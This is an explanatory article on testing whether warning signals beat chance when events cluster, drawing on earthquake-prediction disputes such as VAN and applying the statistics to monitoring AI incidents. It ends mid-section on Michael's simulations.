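# Testing whether a warning signal beats chance when incidents cluster: earthquake forecast tests applied to AI incidents

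## Alarms, incidents and what it means to beat chance

A warning signal is a measurement that people watch because it may change before some unwanted event. Seismologists have proposed many for earthquakes, including radon in groundwater, odd animal behaviour and electric currents in the ground. While debating these signals, they developed statistical tests of whether a signal comes before earthquakes more often than expected by chance. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence. Developers and outside researchers who monitor AI systems in use want a measurement, such as the number of conversations that an automatic filter flags, that warns them before someone misuses a system or the system fails. If that number rose before several such cases last year, they would need to determine whether it predicted them or rose beforehand by chance.

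A list of incidents that followed a rise in the signal cannot show whether the signal beats chance, however long the list is. It leaves out the rises that no incident followed and the incidents that no rise preceded. It also leaves out how much of the year fell within, say, two weeks after a rise. If most of the year did, most incidents would have followed a rise even if the two were unrelated.

### A small example

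A company runs a chat assistant and keeps a record for 200 days. An *incident* is an AI event that the company wants to predict, such as a confirmed case of the assistant helping a user commit fraud. "Event" is the general term, which also covers earthquakes. Ten incidents occur during the 200 days. The *monitoring signal* is the daily count of flagged conversations. Whenever the count passes a limit set beforehand, the company declares an *alarm*, a stated period in which it expects an incident. Each alarm in this example lasts ten days. An alarm can also be limited to a place or, for AI incidents, to a particular system.

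The count passes the limit five times, starting five ten-day alarms. Two of them begin halfway through the one before, so together the five cover 40 days instead of 50. *Coverage* is the share of the tested time that lies under alarm, counting overlaps once. Here it is 40 days out of 200, or 20%. The five incidents that fall inside an alarm are *hits*, and the five that fall outside every alarm are *misses*. One alarm contains no incident, so it is a *false alarm*. The *base rate* is how often incidents occur whether or not there is an alarm, here once every 20 days.

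Half of the incidents occurred during an alarm, and an incident followed four out of five alarms. People who propose warning signals tend to report figures like these, but they don't establish that a signal beats chance. An alarm that never ends, for example, misses no incidents. In *Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, the report of an international commission that the Italian government set up after the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, Jordan, Chen and colleagues (2011) give the example of a prediction that an earthquake above magnitude 4 will strike somewhere in Italy within the next year. They call such a prediction reliable because it is almost certain to come true, but not skilful because anyone with a catalogue of past Italian earthquakes could have made it.

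We can use coverage to calculate how many hits to expect by chance. If the ten incidents had fallen on random days, a fifth of them, or two, would have landed under alarm on average. In fact, five did. The *gain* is the number of hits divided by the number expected by chance, which here is 2.5. We still need to find out how often chance alone would produce as many as five hits when the average is two.

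### Chance as a hypothesis

Statisticians start from a *null hypothesis*, the explanation that a test is meant to rule out. Here the null hypothesis is that the alarms are unrelated to the incidents, so each incident has a 20% chance of falling under an alarm. The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. For ten incidents, the probability of five or more hits is about 3.3%, so p = 0.033. By convention, researchers reject the null hypothesis when p is 0.05 or less.

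If only chance is at work, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, as Riedel (1996) points out in *Statistical Tests for Evaluating Earthquake Prediction Methods*. On average, one worthless signal in twenty will therefore pass the conventional threshold of 0.05. An analyst who tries twenty combinations of limit and alarm length on the same record has about twenty chances to pass by luck. For this reason, Kagan (1996), in *VAN earthquake predictions*, asks for a lower threshold wherever someone has adjusted the rules or examined several cases. The probability that a signal is worthless also depends on how believable it was before the test, so the p-value of 0.033 is not that probability.

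In their earthquake papers, Riedel, Kagan and others of that period call the p-value a "significance level", a term statisticians now usually keep for the threshold, such as 0.05. A significance level of 0.999 in those papers is a very poor result, because it means that chance alone would almost always have done at least as well.

The figure of 3.3% also depends on the assumption that incidents follow a *Poisson process*, meaning that they occur independently of each other and at a constant average rate. An incident tomorrow is then just as likely whether the last one happened yesterday or two months ago. With a rate of λ events per day, the expected number in t days is λt, and the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−λt). At the company's base rate of one incident every 20 days, a ten-day alarm period chosen at random has an expected count of 0.5 incidents and a 39% chance of containing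 at least one.

### Mainshocks, foreshocks and aftershocks

The chance of an earthquake does depend on when earlier ones happened. Earthquakes come in bursts that seismologists call sequences. The United States Geological Survey (USGS) page *Foreshocks, aftershocks* defines the mainshock as the largest earthquake in a sequence. Aftershocks are smaller earthquakes that follow the mainshock in the same area over days to years, becoming less frequent with time. Foreshocks are smaller earthquakes that came before the mainshock.

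Nobody can apply these names until the sequence is over. On 30 March 2009 a magnitude 4.1 earthquake shook the area around L'Aquila, the strongest until then in a series that had begun in January. It became a foreshock on 6 April, when a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed more than 300 people. If nothing larger had followed, it would have remained the largest event of a minor swarm. According to USGS's *What is the probability that an earthquake is a foreshock*, about 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within a week. Jordan and colleagues add that seismologists cannot physically distinguish the members of a sequence from unrelated background earthquakes, so any rule for sorting them is partly a matter of choice.

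Clustering seriously complicates a test of alarms. If one alarm happens to cover a burst of earthquakes, it scores many hits at once, and the Poisson calculation treats each hit as independent. AI incidents could cluster in a similar way, for example if a method that bypasses an assistant's safeguards spread from one user to many others.

### The dispute over the VAN method

Much of what seismologists know about testing alarms under these conditions comes from a dispute over Greek earthquakes. In 1981 three physicists at the University of Athens, Panayiotis Varotsos, K. Alexopoulos and K. Nomicos, reported that low-frequency electric signals in the ground came before earthquakes in Greece. Their method became known as VAN, after their initials. Mulargia and Gasperini (1992) recount in *Evaluating the statistical validity beyond chance of 'VAN' earthquake precursors* that within a few years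 the group was writing of a "one-to-one correspondence" between signals and earthquakes. Some scientists welcomed the method as a breakthrough, but most seismologists doubted it.

VAN became the main test case for three reasons. First, the group issued dated predictions and published a complete list of the 32 it made from January 1987 to November 1989, which outsiders could compare with an existing earthquake catalogue. Few proposed precursors have such a record. Second, Greece has so many earthquakes that predictions often succeed by chance. Third, the criteria for success were loose. Mulargia and Gasperini found alarm lengths of 11 and 22 days, distance limits of 30 and 120 kilometres, and several magnitude thresholds in a single VAN publication, and had to test the combinations.

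Researchers examined predictions from the same years and reached opposite conclusions. Mulargia and Gasperini attributed the successes to chance, while *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* (1996) compared VAN with random draws from past earthquakes and found a p-value below 0.001. *Geophysical Research Letters* published a special section on the dispute in 1996, which Geller (1996) introduced in *Debate on evaluation of the VAN Method*. Kagan and Jackson (1996) argued in *Statistical Tests of VAN Earthquake Predictions* that the range of opinions showed seismology needed a general strategy for evaluating prediction methods.

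Two years later *Physics Today* printed letters from both sides. The VAN group said it estimates an earthquake's magnitude to within 0.7 units and its location to within about 100 kilometres, up to several weeks ahead. It said it sends these predictions to the Greek authorities and 30 foreign institutes beforehand. The group claimed to have successfully predicted 10 of the 14 Greek earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more between January 1987 and June 1995, and cited independent groups that had found its results statistically significant.

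Critics argued that anyone making predictions in Greece would have had most of these successes. Stavrakakis, director of the institute that monitors Greek earthquakes, wrote in *Claims of Success in Using Geoelectrical Precursors to Predict Earthquakes Are Criticized* that "anyone can predict aftershocks". In the same exchange, Robert Geller and four other scientists counted 63 VAN predictions in those eight and a half years, with alarms that could stay open for one or two months. Laid end to end, 63 two-month alarms would last ten and a half years, longer than the period itself. Geller's group also complained that the promised warning time had grown from minutes or hours in 1981 to a month or two.

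Greece has an earthquake of magnitude 5 about every 20 days, the same rate as the company's incidents. A two-month alarm for the whole country would contain three of them on average and, if they follow a Poisson process, would have a 95% chance of containing at least one. The tolerance on magnitude also helps the forecaster. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so lowering the minimum by 0.7 makes qualifying events about five times as common.

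Varotsos and two colleagues replied to the letters that such calculations ignore location. A VAN prediction names a circle 100 kilometres in radius, and about 30 such circles would cover the test area of 1,000 by 1,000 kilometres. That is a fair point, although earthquakes cluster along certain faults, so a forecaster who always names the busiest circle does much better than one in 30. They also accused the critics of counting aftershocks as independent events in a Poisson calculation, and of mistaking an expected number of earthquakes for a probability, which had led to "probabilities" as high as 11. That last distinction is sound, whoever missed it. If earthquakes follow a Poisson distribution and three are expected, the probability of at least one is 95%.

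Seismologists have mostly sided with the critics. Jordan and colleagues concluded in 2011 that later testing had failed to validate the VAN group's claimed prediction capability. The group has not conceded, and its 2018 re-test, *Statistical Significance of Earth's Electric and Magnetic Field Variations Preceding Earthquakes*, finds that the signals are significant precursors at four lead times, the shortest 3 to 9 days and the longest 58 to 62 days.

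### Preceding, predicting and sharing a cause

The question "does this warning signal work?" can mean at least three things, and a signal may do well on one and badly on another.

Beating chance can mean that the signal tends to come before events. Riedel separates this from the success of the VAN forecasts. The electric signals might come before earthquakes more often than expected by chance, yet the forecasts could still fail because the group set the time windows badly. If the company's flagged conversations usually rose 15 days before an incident, its ten-day alarms would miss nearly every incident, even though the signal contained a real warning. One can check for this by measuring the wait from each signal to the next event and testing whether the waits are shorter than expected by chance. Riedel cautions that clustering of the events affects this check too.

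A more demanding question is whether the signal improves a *forecast*, a statement of probabilities, that already uses past events. I think this question matters most to someone deciding whether to pay for a monitoring signal. When events cluster, yesterday's event is a warning. Kagan found that raising an alarm after every strong Greek earthquake, with no electrical measurements, did as well as VAN. Something similar could happen to the company. An incident gets into the news, other users imitate it, the filter flags the imitators, and a few of them succeed. The count of flagged conversations rises before the later incidents, but it gives the company no information beyond what it already had from the first incident. Jordan and colleagues define skill as performance relative to a reference method, and warn that a naive reference, such as earthquakes scattered at random in time and space,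 inflates it.

A signal and an event may also share a cause. Kanamori (1996), in *A seismologist's view of VAN*, thought the correlation between the electric signals and large Greek earthquakes looked significant, and suggested that the signals reflect gas and water flowing through the Earth's crust across the region. If so, the same regional activity produces both the signals and the earthquakes. For an AI company, the obvious shared cause is growth. If a product launch brings in a million new users, flagged conversations and incidents both go up. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, warn that raw incident counts reflect the scale of use and people's readiness to report as well as the harm per use.

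A signal of this kind may still give useful warning, and may even improve on a forecast based on past incidents. But it is a poor guide to prevention, because a company that retuned its filter to flag fewer conversations would have as many incidents as before. The connection between the signal and incidents can also disappear without notice, for instance if the next wave of users is different.

Timing alone seldom shows which of these situations applies, so evidence about mechanism has to come from elsewhere. Jackson (1996), in *Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Standards Applied to the VAN Method*, proposed criteria for a candidate precursor that has not yet been statistically proven: its location should bear a reasonable relation to that of the earthquake, it should have been shown to respond to stress or strain in the rock, and it should vary during the earthquake as well as before. Jackson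 judged that VAN met none of the three. On the last, the VAN group replied that its instruments filter out the fast changes that accompany the earthquake itself. For flagged conversations, the closest equivalent to Jackson's location test would be to check whether the flagged accounts are the ones that later caused the incidents.

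## Counting chance hits when base rates differ

The calculation for the company's ten incidents works for any record in which events are equally likely at every moment. If N events occur and alarms cover a share τ of the tested time, the expected number of hits is Nτ, and the number of hits follows the binomial distribution:

P(k hits) = N! / (k! (N − k)!) × τ^k × (1 − τ)^(N − k)

Adding these probabilities from the observed number of hits up to N gives the p-value, which for the company was 0.033.

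Many researchers use a Poisson distribution with the same mean, μ = Nτ, because it agrees closely with the binomial when coverage is small and events are many. Here coverage is 20%, which is not small, and the Poisson version gives p = 0.053. That is above the conventional 0.05 threshold, whereas the binomial value is below it. The binomial value is correct because ten incidents can produce at most ten hits, while a Poisson count has no upper limit.

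*Gambling scores in earthquake prediction analysis* (Molchan and Romashkova, 2010) applied the binomial test to M8, an algorithm for predicting earthquakes of magnitude 8 and above worldwide. Between 1992 and 2009, 18 earthquakes of magnitude 8.0 to 8.5 struck the monitored area, and 10 of them fell inside alarms. Coverage was an estimated 32.5%, so chance would produce 5.85 hits on average, and p = 0.037. At the estimate's upper limit of 35.4%, p rises to 0.064. One more earthquake would then change p to 0.038 if it was a hit or 0.094 if it was a miss.

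A few events can give stronger evidence of skill when alarms cover less of the time. CN is an algorithm that issues alarms for strong earthquakes in three regions of Italy, and in one region it had four hits out of five. Molchan, Peresan and Romashkova (2017) pointed out in *Comment on "Assessing CN earthquake predictions in Italy"* that such a score is unstable, since the next earthquake would change it to either five out of six or four out of six. Taroni, Marzocchi and Roselli (2018) replied in *Reply to the comment on "Assessing CN earthquake predictions in Italy"* that the problem was CN's high coverage. If alarms had covered only 10% of the time, four hits out of five would have given p = 0.0005, and even three would have given 0.009. At 40% coverage, four out of five gives 0.087. Both sides found a p-value of about 0.08 when they combined the three regions.

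### Mulargia and Gasperini's formula

Mulargia and Gasperini tested VAN with a version of the same calculation, which they set out in their Appendix A. Take M alarms, each w days long, and N earthquakes in a record of T days. If the alarms do not overlap, they cover Mw/T of the record, and the expected number of hits is

μ = M × N × w / T

The p-value is the Poisson probability of at least as many hits as VAN had. In one case, VAN made five predictions of magnitude 5.8 or more, each with a 22-day alarm, and 19 earthquakes in the 1,065-day record were close enough in magnitude to count. The formula gives 1.96 expected hits. Two predictions were correct, so p = 0.58.

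The formula is valid only if alarms and earthquakes each occur at a steady average rate and no two events of the same kind coincide. There must be many earthquakes, and they must follow a Poisson process, a condition that clustered earthquakes don't meet. The alarms may cluster, but few can overlap, and their combined length must be a small part of the record.

VAN's alarms were so long and numerous that some overlapped, so adding up their lengths overstates how much of the record they covered. The 29 alarms of 22 days add up to 638 days, or 0.6 of the record. Kagan calculated that alarms placed at random would cover 0.45 of it, which is 1 − e^(−0.6), and measured the actual coverage at 0.42. Using the sum instead of the actual coverage makes the test too hard on the forecaster. With eight hits out of ten independent earthquakes, a coverage of 0.6 gives p = 0.17, while 0.42 gives p = 0.02.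 By the same correction, the 63 two-month alarms whose lengths Geller's group added together would cover about 71% of the eight and a half years if they started at random.

### Why a perfect method could fail

The VAN group had a more damaging objection, which concerned an ideal method that predicts every earthquake above a certain magnitude and never raises a false alarm. Polygiannakis, Eftaxias and Vallianatos (1993), in *Evaluation of the Success of Earthquake Predictions Beyond Chance*, argued that Mulargia and Gasperini's procedure could attribute even these predictions to chance, and with more confidence the more earthquakes the method predicted. Tselentis and Melis (1996), who did not belong to the VAN group, reached the same conclusion in *A note on evaluating VAN earthquake predictions*. Their example was a perfect forecast of all 17 earthquakes of magnitude 5.3 or more in the Greek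 test area from 1983 to 1985, according to Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996) in *Reply to "A note on evaluating VAN earthquake predictions"*.

In Mulargia and Gasperini's published tables, the observed figure counts each correct prediction once, however many earthquakes fell inside its alarm, but the expected figure counts every earthquake inside every alarm. In their broadest case, with 29 predictions and 547 earthquakes, the formula gives 29 × 547 × 22 / 1,065, or about 328 expected hits. VAN had 28 correct predictions and a p-value of 1.000, and the p-value would have been the same if all 29 had been correct.

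Each 22-day alarm in that case had 11.3 expected earthquakes, which explains the "probabilities" as high as 11 that the VAN group complained of. Varotsos, Eftaxias and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply I to "VAN"*, credit the discovery of the mistake to Rhoades and Evison (1996), in *The VAN earthquake predictions*. The correct probability that an alarm of w days contains at least one of N randomly timed events is

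1 − (1 − w/T)^N

This expression is now standard in tests for coincidence between two series of events, such as the one in *Event coincidence analysis for quantifying statistical interrelationships between event time series* (2015). For a 22-day alarm and 547 earthquakes, the expression exceeds 0.9999. Almost any alarm would have succeeded, so no number of successes could have demonstrated skill in timing.

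How well the objection holds depends on which earthquakes the tester counts. If each of the 17 perfect predictions has a 22-day alarm and the tester counts only the 17 earthquakes that the method set out to predict, Mulargia and Gasperini's formula gives 5.8 hits expected by chance over the three years. The perfect method then passes easily, with p about 0.0001. It fails at the 0.05 threshold once the tester counts 32 earthquakes. Lowering the minimum magnitude by 0.7, as their tolerance on magnitude can do, would raise the count to about 85 earthquakes and the expected hits to 29, although only 17 successes are possible.

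The error therefore comes from counting events that the method never tried to predict, and from counting all of them when a prediction can succeed only once. The VAN group largely agreed. Varotsos, Eftaxias and colleagues (1996), in *Basic principles for evaluating an earthquake prediction method*, object to the use of different magnitude thresholds for earthquakes and predictions. Varotsos and Lazaridou (1996), in *Reply to "Difficulty of statistical evaluation of an earthquake prediction method"*, write that the paradox disappears once one corrects some of the mistakes.

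This invalidates the results based on dozens or hundreds of earthquakes but hardly affects those for the largest ones. There were five earthquakes of magnitude 5.8 or more, so a 22-day alarm had 0.103 expected earthquakes, close to its 0.099 probability of containing at least one. VAN had 18 predictions that could have matched these earthquakes. The formula gives 1.9 expected hits, and VAN had three (p = 0.285). Hits on all five would have narrowly passed the test, with p = 0.04.

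Even there the test was biased against VAN. A prediction counted as correct only if it lay within 120 kilometres of the earthquake, but the number expected by chance included earthquakes anywhere in the region. Varotsos and colleagues estimate that accounting for location reduces the probability of a chance success by more than a factor of ten. With five earthquakes and this bias, a p-value of 0.285 is weak evidence either way.

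These flaws in the test do not show that VAN worked. In *VAN*, Mulargia and Gasperini (1996) repeated their analysis under the VAN group's updated rules and reached the same conclusion. They also found no significant association between a separate set of predictions from 1990 to 1992 and later earthquakes.

An AI company could make the same mistake by testing alarms for serious fraud against a log of every minor policy violation. It would quickly discover the mistake if it first ran the test on an imaginary perfect signal.

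### Alarms with unequal chances

The solution is to count successful alarms, those that contain at least one event, and to calculate the probability p_j that each alarm j would succeed by chance. Under a Poisson process with rate λ_j, an alarm lasting t_j days has p_j = 1 − e^(−λ_j t_j). This probability can range from near 0 for a short alarm in a quiet area to near 1 for a long alarm on a busy fault.

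Riedel showed how to test M alarms of this kind together. If they succeed or fail independently, the number of successes has mean and variance

μ = Σ p_j  and  σ² = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)

With enough alarms its distribution is close to a normal, bell-shaped curve. If S alarms succeed, the p-value is approximately

1 − Φ((S − μ − ½) / σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. The ½ is a *continuity correction*. Successes come in whole numbers and the normal curve is continuous, so "five or more" has to begin at 4.5.

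Suppose the company now runs 70 AI systems. In any ten-day period, each of 60 quiet systems has a 0.05 probability of an incident, and each of ten busy systems has a 0.40 probability. The average over all 70 is 0.10. A detector raises 20 ten-day alarms, ten on quiet systems and ten on busy ones, and five of the 20 succeed.

An analyst who gives every alarm the average probability of 0.10 expects two successes, so five successes look good, with a gain of 2.5 and a binomial p-value of 0.04. With the correct probabilities, the expected number of successes is μ = 10 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.40 = 4.5, and the variance is σ² = 10 × 0.0475 + 10 × 0.24 = 2.875. The numerator in Riedel's formula is then 5 − 4.5 − 0.5 = 0, which gives p = 0.50, and an exact calculation gives 0.49. The detector only picked out busy systems, which the company could have found in its incident log.

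Riedel also estimates the gain, as S/μ. Here it is 5/4.5, or 1.1. To find the smallest gain that is consistent with the data, multiply every p_j by a factor c and look for the value of c at which the observed result would have a p-value of 0.05:

1 − Φ((S − cμ − ½) / σ_c) = 0.05, with σ_c² = Σ cp_j (1 − cp_j)

(Riedel's preprint leaves out the square on σ_c.) The detector's lower limit is about 0.5, so its alarms could be only half as successful as chance. Ten successes instead of five would have given a gain of 2.2, a p-value of about 0.002 and a lower limit of 1.5. No probability can exceed 1, so c cannot exceed 2.5 for a group of alarms that includes busy systems at 0.40.

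The gain is worth reporting because the p-value depends heavily on the number of alarms. If the company raised 2,000 alarms in the same proportions and 500 succeeded, the gain would still be only 1.1, but p would fall to 0.002. Riedel expected a realistic accounting of the cost of false alarms to show that many prediction schemes were "economically useless, but statistically significant".

### When averaging hides skill

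Averaging base rates can also make a good signal look bad. Kagan imagines five separate regions, each with one alarm that covers a tenth of the period. All five alarms succeed. Four of the regions have one earthquake each. The fifth has 21 but still only one alarm, perhaps because electrical noise there masked most of the signals. Pooling the regions gives 25 earthquakes, a coverage of 0.1 and 2.5 expected hits. The Poisson probability of five or more hits is 11%, so the method fails the test.

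Taking each region separately reverses the result. In each of the four quiet regions, the alarm had a 0.1 probability of catching the region's only earthquake. In the fifth, it had about a 0.89 probability of catching at least one of 21. The probability that it catches at least one earthquake in all five regions is 0.1⁴ × 0.89, which is less than 0.0001.

Riedel's approach leads to the same conclusion, with 1.3 expected successes and five observed, but five alarms are too few for the normal approximation to be accurate. It gives a p-value of about one in a million, almost a hundred times too small. Riedel recommended the approximation because exact calculations took a lot of computing time in the 1990s. They no longer do, so there is little reason to use it for small numbers of alarms.

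Kagan preferred simulation and used it to retest VAN. A computer gives every earthquake in the catalogue a new random time, keeps its place and magnitude the same, and counts how many earthquakes fall inside the real alarms. After a million repetitions, the p-value is the share of runs with at least as many hits as the real record. Every region keeps its own base rate, and overlapping alarms need no special treatment.

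Another solution keeps the simple coverage test but measures coverage as the share of expected events that the alarms cover. Molchan and Romashkova did this for M8, so a stretch of coast with a tenth of the expected large earthquakes counted as a tenth of the total, whatever its size. In the company's case, the 20 alarms cover 29% of the 70 systems. But seven systems have an incident in an average ten-day period, and 4.5 of those are among the 20, so the weighted coverage is 64%.

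All of these methods need base rates. Riedel suggested estimating them from the whole record of Greek earthquakes, including those from before VAN began, which assumes that their geographical pattern has not changed. *Statistical evaluation of the VAN Method using the historic earthquake catalog* follows that approach with earthquakes from 1960 to 1985. VAN's success rate was 67.9%, 1.8 times the average of 37.2% for random draws. Wyss and Allmann (1996), in *Probability of chance correlations of earthquakes with predictions*, also accounted for local differences in earthquake rates but assessed 22 claimed successes one at a time. They judged that 74% had not matched an earthquake as specified, and that another 9% had been more likely than not to succeed by chance. Rhoades and Evison attribute such widely different conclusions to different treatments of how earthquakes vary in space and time.

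Dividing the map into regions does not fully solve the problem either. Taroni and colleagues call their own reference model for CN "very crude" because it spreads earthquakes evenly within each Italian region, although seismologists know they are concentrated in certain parts. Similarly, one customer may account for most of the incidents in an AI company's "busy system".

### Gambling scores

Riedel's count gives every success the same weight, although an alarm with a 2% chance of succeeding was a harder prediction than one with a 40% chance. Gambling scores give more credit for the harder prediction. In *Gambler's scores for earthquake prediction*, Zhuang devised one for forecasters who make predictions at irregular times and places. The forecaster stakes one credit of reputation on each alarm, and a reference model sets the odds. If the model gives the alarm a probability p of succeeding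 by chance, a success earns (1 − p)/p credits and a failure loses the stake. The average return is zero if the model is right, because p × (1 − p)/p − (1 − p) = 0.

A successful alarm would earn 1.5 credits on one of the company's busy systems and 19 on a quiet one. If all five successful alarms were on busy systems, the detector would lose 7.5 credits overall, but if one of the five were on a quiet system, it would gain 10.

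Zechar and Zhuang (2010), in *Risk and return*, used this score on Reverse Tracing of Precursors (RTP), an algorithm that declares alarms based on chains of small earthquakes. The alarms typically last nine months. RTP drew international news coverage in 2003, when its developers claimed two successful predictions. By 2009 they had issued 29 alarms for parts of Japan, North America, Italy and the North Pacific, each with a 1% to 29% probability of succeeding by chance. At most six succeeded, and four of those are disputed.

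| Alarm | Chance probability | Credits for a success | Reason for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Japan | 29.1% | 2.4 | The developers first presented it as a success in hindsight and gave no duration |
| 2, California | 2.3% | 43.1 | The memo gave no time window and did not define the target earthquake |
| 5, Italy | 17.6% | 4.7 | The earthquake reached the required 5.5 on one magnitude scale but not on the scale in the alarm |
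| 10, Japan | 2.6% | 37.4 | The developers declared it after the earthquake, because of late data |
| 18, Japan | 16.2% | 5.2 | None |
| 23, North Pacific | 6.4% | 14.7 | None |

Under a generous reading that counts all six successes, RTP gained 84.4 credits. Under a strict reading, Zechar and Zhuang left out alarms 1, 2 and 10 and counted alarm 5 as a failure, and RTP lost 4.15 credits. They compared these totals with those of a million simulated gamblers who bet at random for or against the same alarms, using the model's probabilities. Fewer than 0.009% of the gamblers beat RTP under the generous reading, and almost 94% did under the strict one. Alarms 2 and 10 account for 80 of the 84.4 credits, so the result depends mainly on whether a vaguely worded memo and a late announcement count as valid alarms.

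In Riedel's count, the 29 probabilities add up to 2.3 successes expected by chance. RTP had six, which gives a p-value of about 0.02. Under the strict reading, chance would produce 1.9 successes and RTP had two.

Molchan and Romashkova object that the simulation differs from an ordinary significance test. It keeps the earthquakes as they happened and varies the bets, so it shows whether cancelling some RTP alarms at random would have improved the score, but not how often earthquakes unrelated to the alarms would have matched them equally well. They also consider any statistical verdict on RTP premature with so few earthquakes.

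The score also leaves out misses. Zechar and Zhuang treat the absence of an alarm as a decision not to bet, so RTP lost nothing for seven large earthquakes outside its alarms, including the one that struck L'Aquila in 2009. They defend this by arguing that RTP never issued a forecast that an area was safe. For a company that relies on alarms to catch incidents, leaving out misses would be a serious omission.

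Another weakness of Zhuang's score is that its largest rewards depend on the smallest and least certain probabilities. Molchan and Romashkova showed this with M8. When they changed the chance probability of one successful alarm from 0.15 to 0.05, the p-value from Zhuang's score fell from 0.048 to 0.010. When they estimated the base rates from 63 very large earthquakes instead of about 8,500 smaller ones, that p-value fell from 0.048 to 0.009, while the p-value from the coverage test fell only from 0.037 to 0.032. The coverage test is steadier because it uses only the relative rates of different places, so doubling every rate doesn't change its result. A company with a few years of incident records would have very uncertain probabilities for systems that rarely have incidents, where a single successful warning earns the most credits.

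## How clustering breaks the independence assumption

The binomial calculation assumes that the company's ten incidents are independent. *Clustering* means that events bunch in time more than independent events would, and it can arise in three ways.

One event can trigger another, as when a large earthquake sets off aftershocks or users learn a fraud method from news of an earlier case. Several events can also share a cause. For example, a faulty update can weaken the assistant's safeguards and lead to repeated incidents until someone fixes it. Finally, the rate can drift over months, for instance because the product gains users, so that incidents are concentrated at one end of the record.

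A quick check for clustering is to look at the gaps between events. In a Poisson process the gaps follow an exponential distribution, so *Earthquake Forecasting with ETAS.inlabru* (2025) divides each gap by the average gap and compares the result with that distribution. Too many short gaps indicate clustering, but not which of the three sources produced it.

### A model in which events trigger events

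The standard model of triggering is the *self-exciting process*, in which each event temporarily raises the rate of further events:

λ(t) = μ + Σ g(t − t_i)

Here λ(t) is the rate at time t, μ is a constant background rate, and the sum runs over all earlier events, at times t_i. The function g gives the extra rate an event contributes after a given delay. The area under g is α, the average number of events that each event triggers directly. The model needs α below 1, because otherwise the bursts could grow without limit.

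Suppose the company has a background rate of one incident every 40 days and α = 0.5. Each background incident triggers half an incident on average, which triggers a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α) = 2 incidents, including the original. The overall rate is therefore one incident every 20 days, the same base rate as before. If the extra rate after an incident fades exponentially with an average delay of four days, it starts at 0.5/4 = 0.125 per day. Just after an isolated incident, the total rate is 0.025 + 0.125 = 0.15 per day, six times the background rate.

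Seismologists use a clustering model called the epidemic-type aftershock sequence (ETAS) model, in which larger earthquakes trigger more aftershocks. It is one of the two main types of clustering model that the official forecasting agencies of Italy, New Zealand and the United States use, according to *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California* (Bayona, Serafini and colleagues, 2026).

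Triggering makes the number of events in a long period much more variable. In a Poisson process the variance of the count equals its mean. To find the variance in the self-exciting model, let S be the size of a group, meaning a background event and everything that descends from it. The first event triggers a Poisson number of others, with mean α, and each of those starts a smaller group that behaves like the whole. The variance of S is then α E[S²], where E stands for the average. The variance is also E[S²] minus the square of the mean, so

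E[S²] = α E[S²] + 1/(1 − α)², which gives E[S²] = 1/(1 − α)³

Over T days there are μT background events on average. The total count has mean μT/(1 − α) and variance μT × E[S²] = μT/(1 − α)³. A Poisson count's variance equals its mean, so the variance here is 1/(1 − α)² times that of a Poisson count with the same mean.

At α = 0.5 the factor is 4, and at α = 0.8 it is 25. A company that expects 100 incidents per period would see about 80 to 120 in most periods under a Poisson process, but about 60 to 140 if α = 0.5. The formula holds only for periods much longer than a typical group. In a period of a few hours, incidents have little time to trigger others, so the count is close to Poisson.

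A shared cause or a drifting rate also adds variance. If a month's expected incident count is 2 when the safeguards work and 8 when an update has broken them, and both cases are equally likely, the mean is 5. The variance is 14, with 5 from ordinary chance and 9 from the changing rate.

### Thirty incidents that count as ten

The extra variance makes a worthless alarm more likely to score many hits by luck. Suppose the company now has 30 incidents on record, alarms cover 20% of the time, and 12 incidents fall under alarm. Chance would produce six on average. The binomial p-value is 0.0095, which looks like strong evidence that the alarm works.

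Now suppose that the incidents came in ten groups of three, each short enough to fall wholly inside or wholly outside an alarm. There are then only ten independent events, four of which fell under alarm. At 20% coverage, the probability of four or more out of ten doing so by chance is 0.12. The gain is 2 in both calculations, but the evidence for it is much weaker in this one.

An analyst who ignored the groups would need at least 11 hits out of 30 for a p-value below 0.05, and would expect a worthless signal to pass 2.6% of the time. When incidents come in groups of three, hits also come in threes, so a signal must hit at least four groups to pass. A worthless signal does this 12% of the time.

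Unequal group sizes make the problem worse. If one of the ten groups contains 12 of the 30 incidents and the other nine contain two each, a single alarm that covers the large group scores 12 hits. The probability of 12 or more hits is now about 0.20, nearly all of it from the chance of covering that group. Group sizes also vary in the self-exciting model, which produces many single events and an occasional long chain. An average group size of three requires α = 2/3, which makes the variance nine times the Poisson value, compared with three times for groups of exactly three.

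Drift can change the expected number of hits as well as the variance. If the company's incidents are independent but 25 of the 30 fall in the second half of the record, along with all the alarms, then the alarms cover 40% of that half. The number of hits expected by chance is then ten instead of six, and 12 hits has a p-value of 0.27.

When a test counts successful alarms, as Riedel's does, clustering has the opposite effect. If incidents are independent and occur every 20 days on average, a ten-day alarm has a 39% chance of containing at least one. If they instead come in tight groups of three, with a group every 60 days on average, the chance falls to 15%, because more ten-day periods contain no incidents. A tester who still used the Poisson figure of 39% would demand too much of the forecaster.

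### Michael's three simulations

A tester can simulate records that cluster like the real one, rather than counting groups by hand, and see how often they match the alarms as well as the real record does. Michael (1996) used this approach in *The Evaluation of VLF Guided Waves as Possible Earthquake Precursors* to measure how much the Poisson assumption had overstated the evidence for one proposed precursor.

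The signals came from Omega, an American radio-navigation system. Between 1983 and 1986, the Russian researcher V. F. Marenko recorded transmissions from Liberia and Réunion at a receiver in Omsk and noted unexplained shifts in their phase. Marenko reported that these shifts came before earthquakes within 1,000 kilometres of the radio path. Marenko's five analyses all gave p-values below 0.01, and all assumed that earthquakes follow a Poisson process.

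Michael opened a prediction window after each anomaly and compared the earthquake rate inside the windows with the rate outside. No theory specified when a window should start or how long it should last, so Michael tried delays of up to 240 hours and durations from 4 to 120 hours, and kept the combination with the largest difference in rates. Michael then ran the same search on each simulated earthquake record, because testing only the winning combination would not account for the others he had tried.

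Michael simulated the earthquakes in three ways. The simplest was a Poisson process. The second used gaps between earthquakes drawn at random from the real record, which reproduced the excess of short gaps. The third also linked each gap to the one before, because in a real aftershock sequence one short gap tends to follow another. Each p-value comes from 1,000 simulated records.

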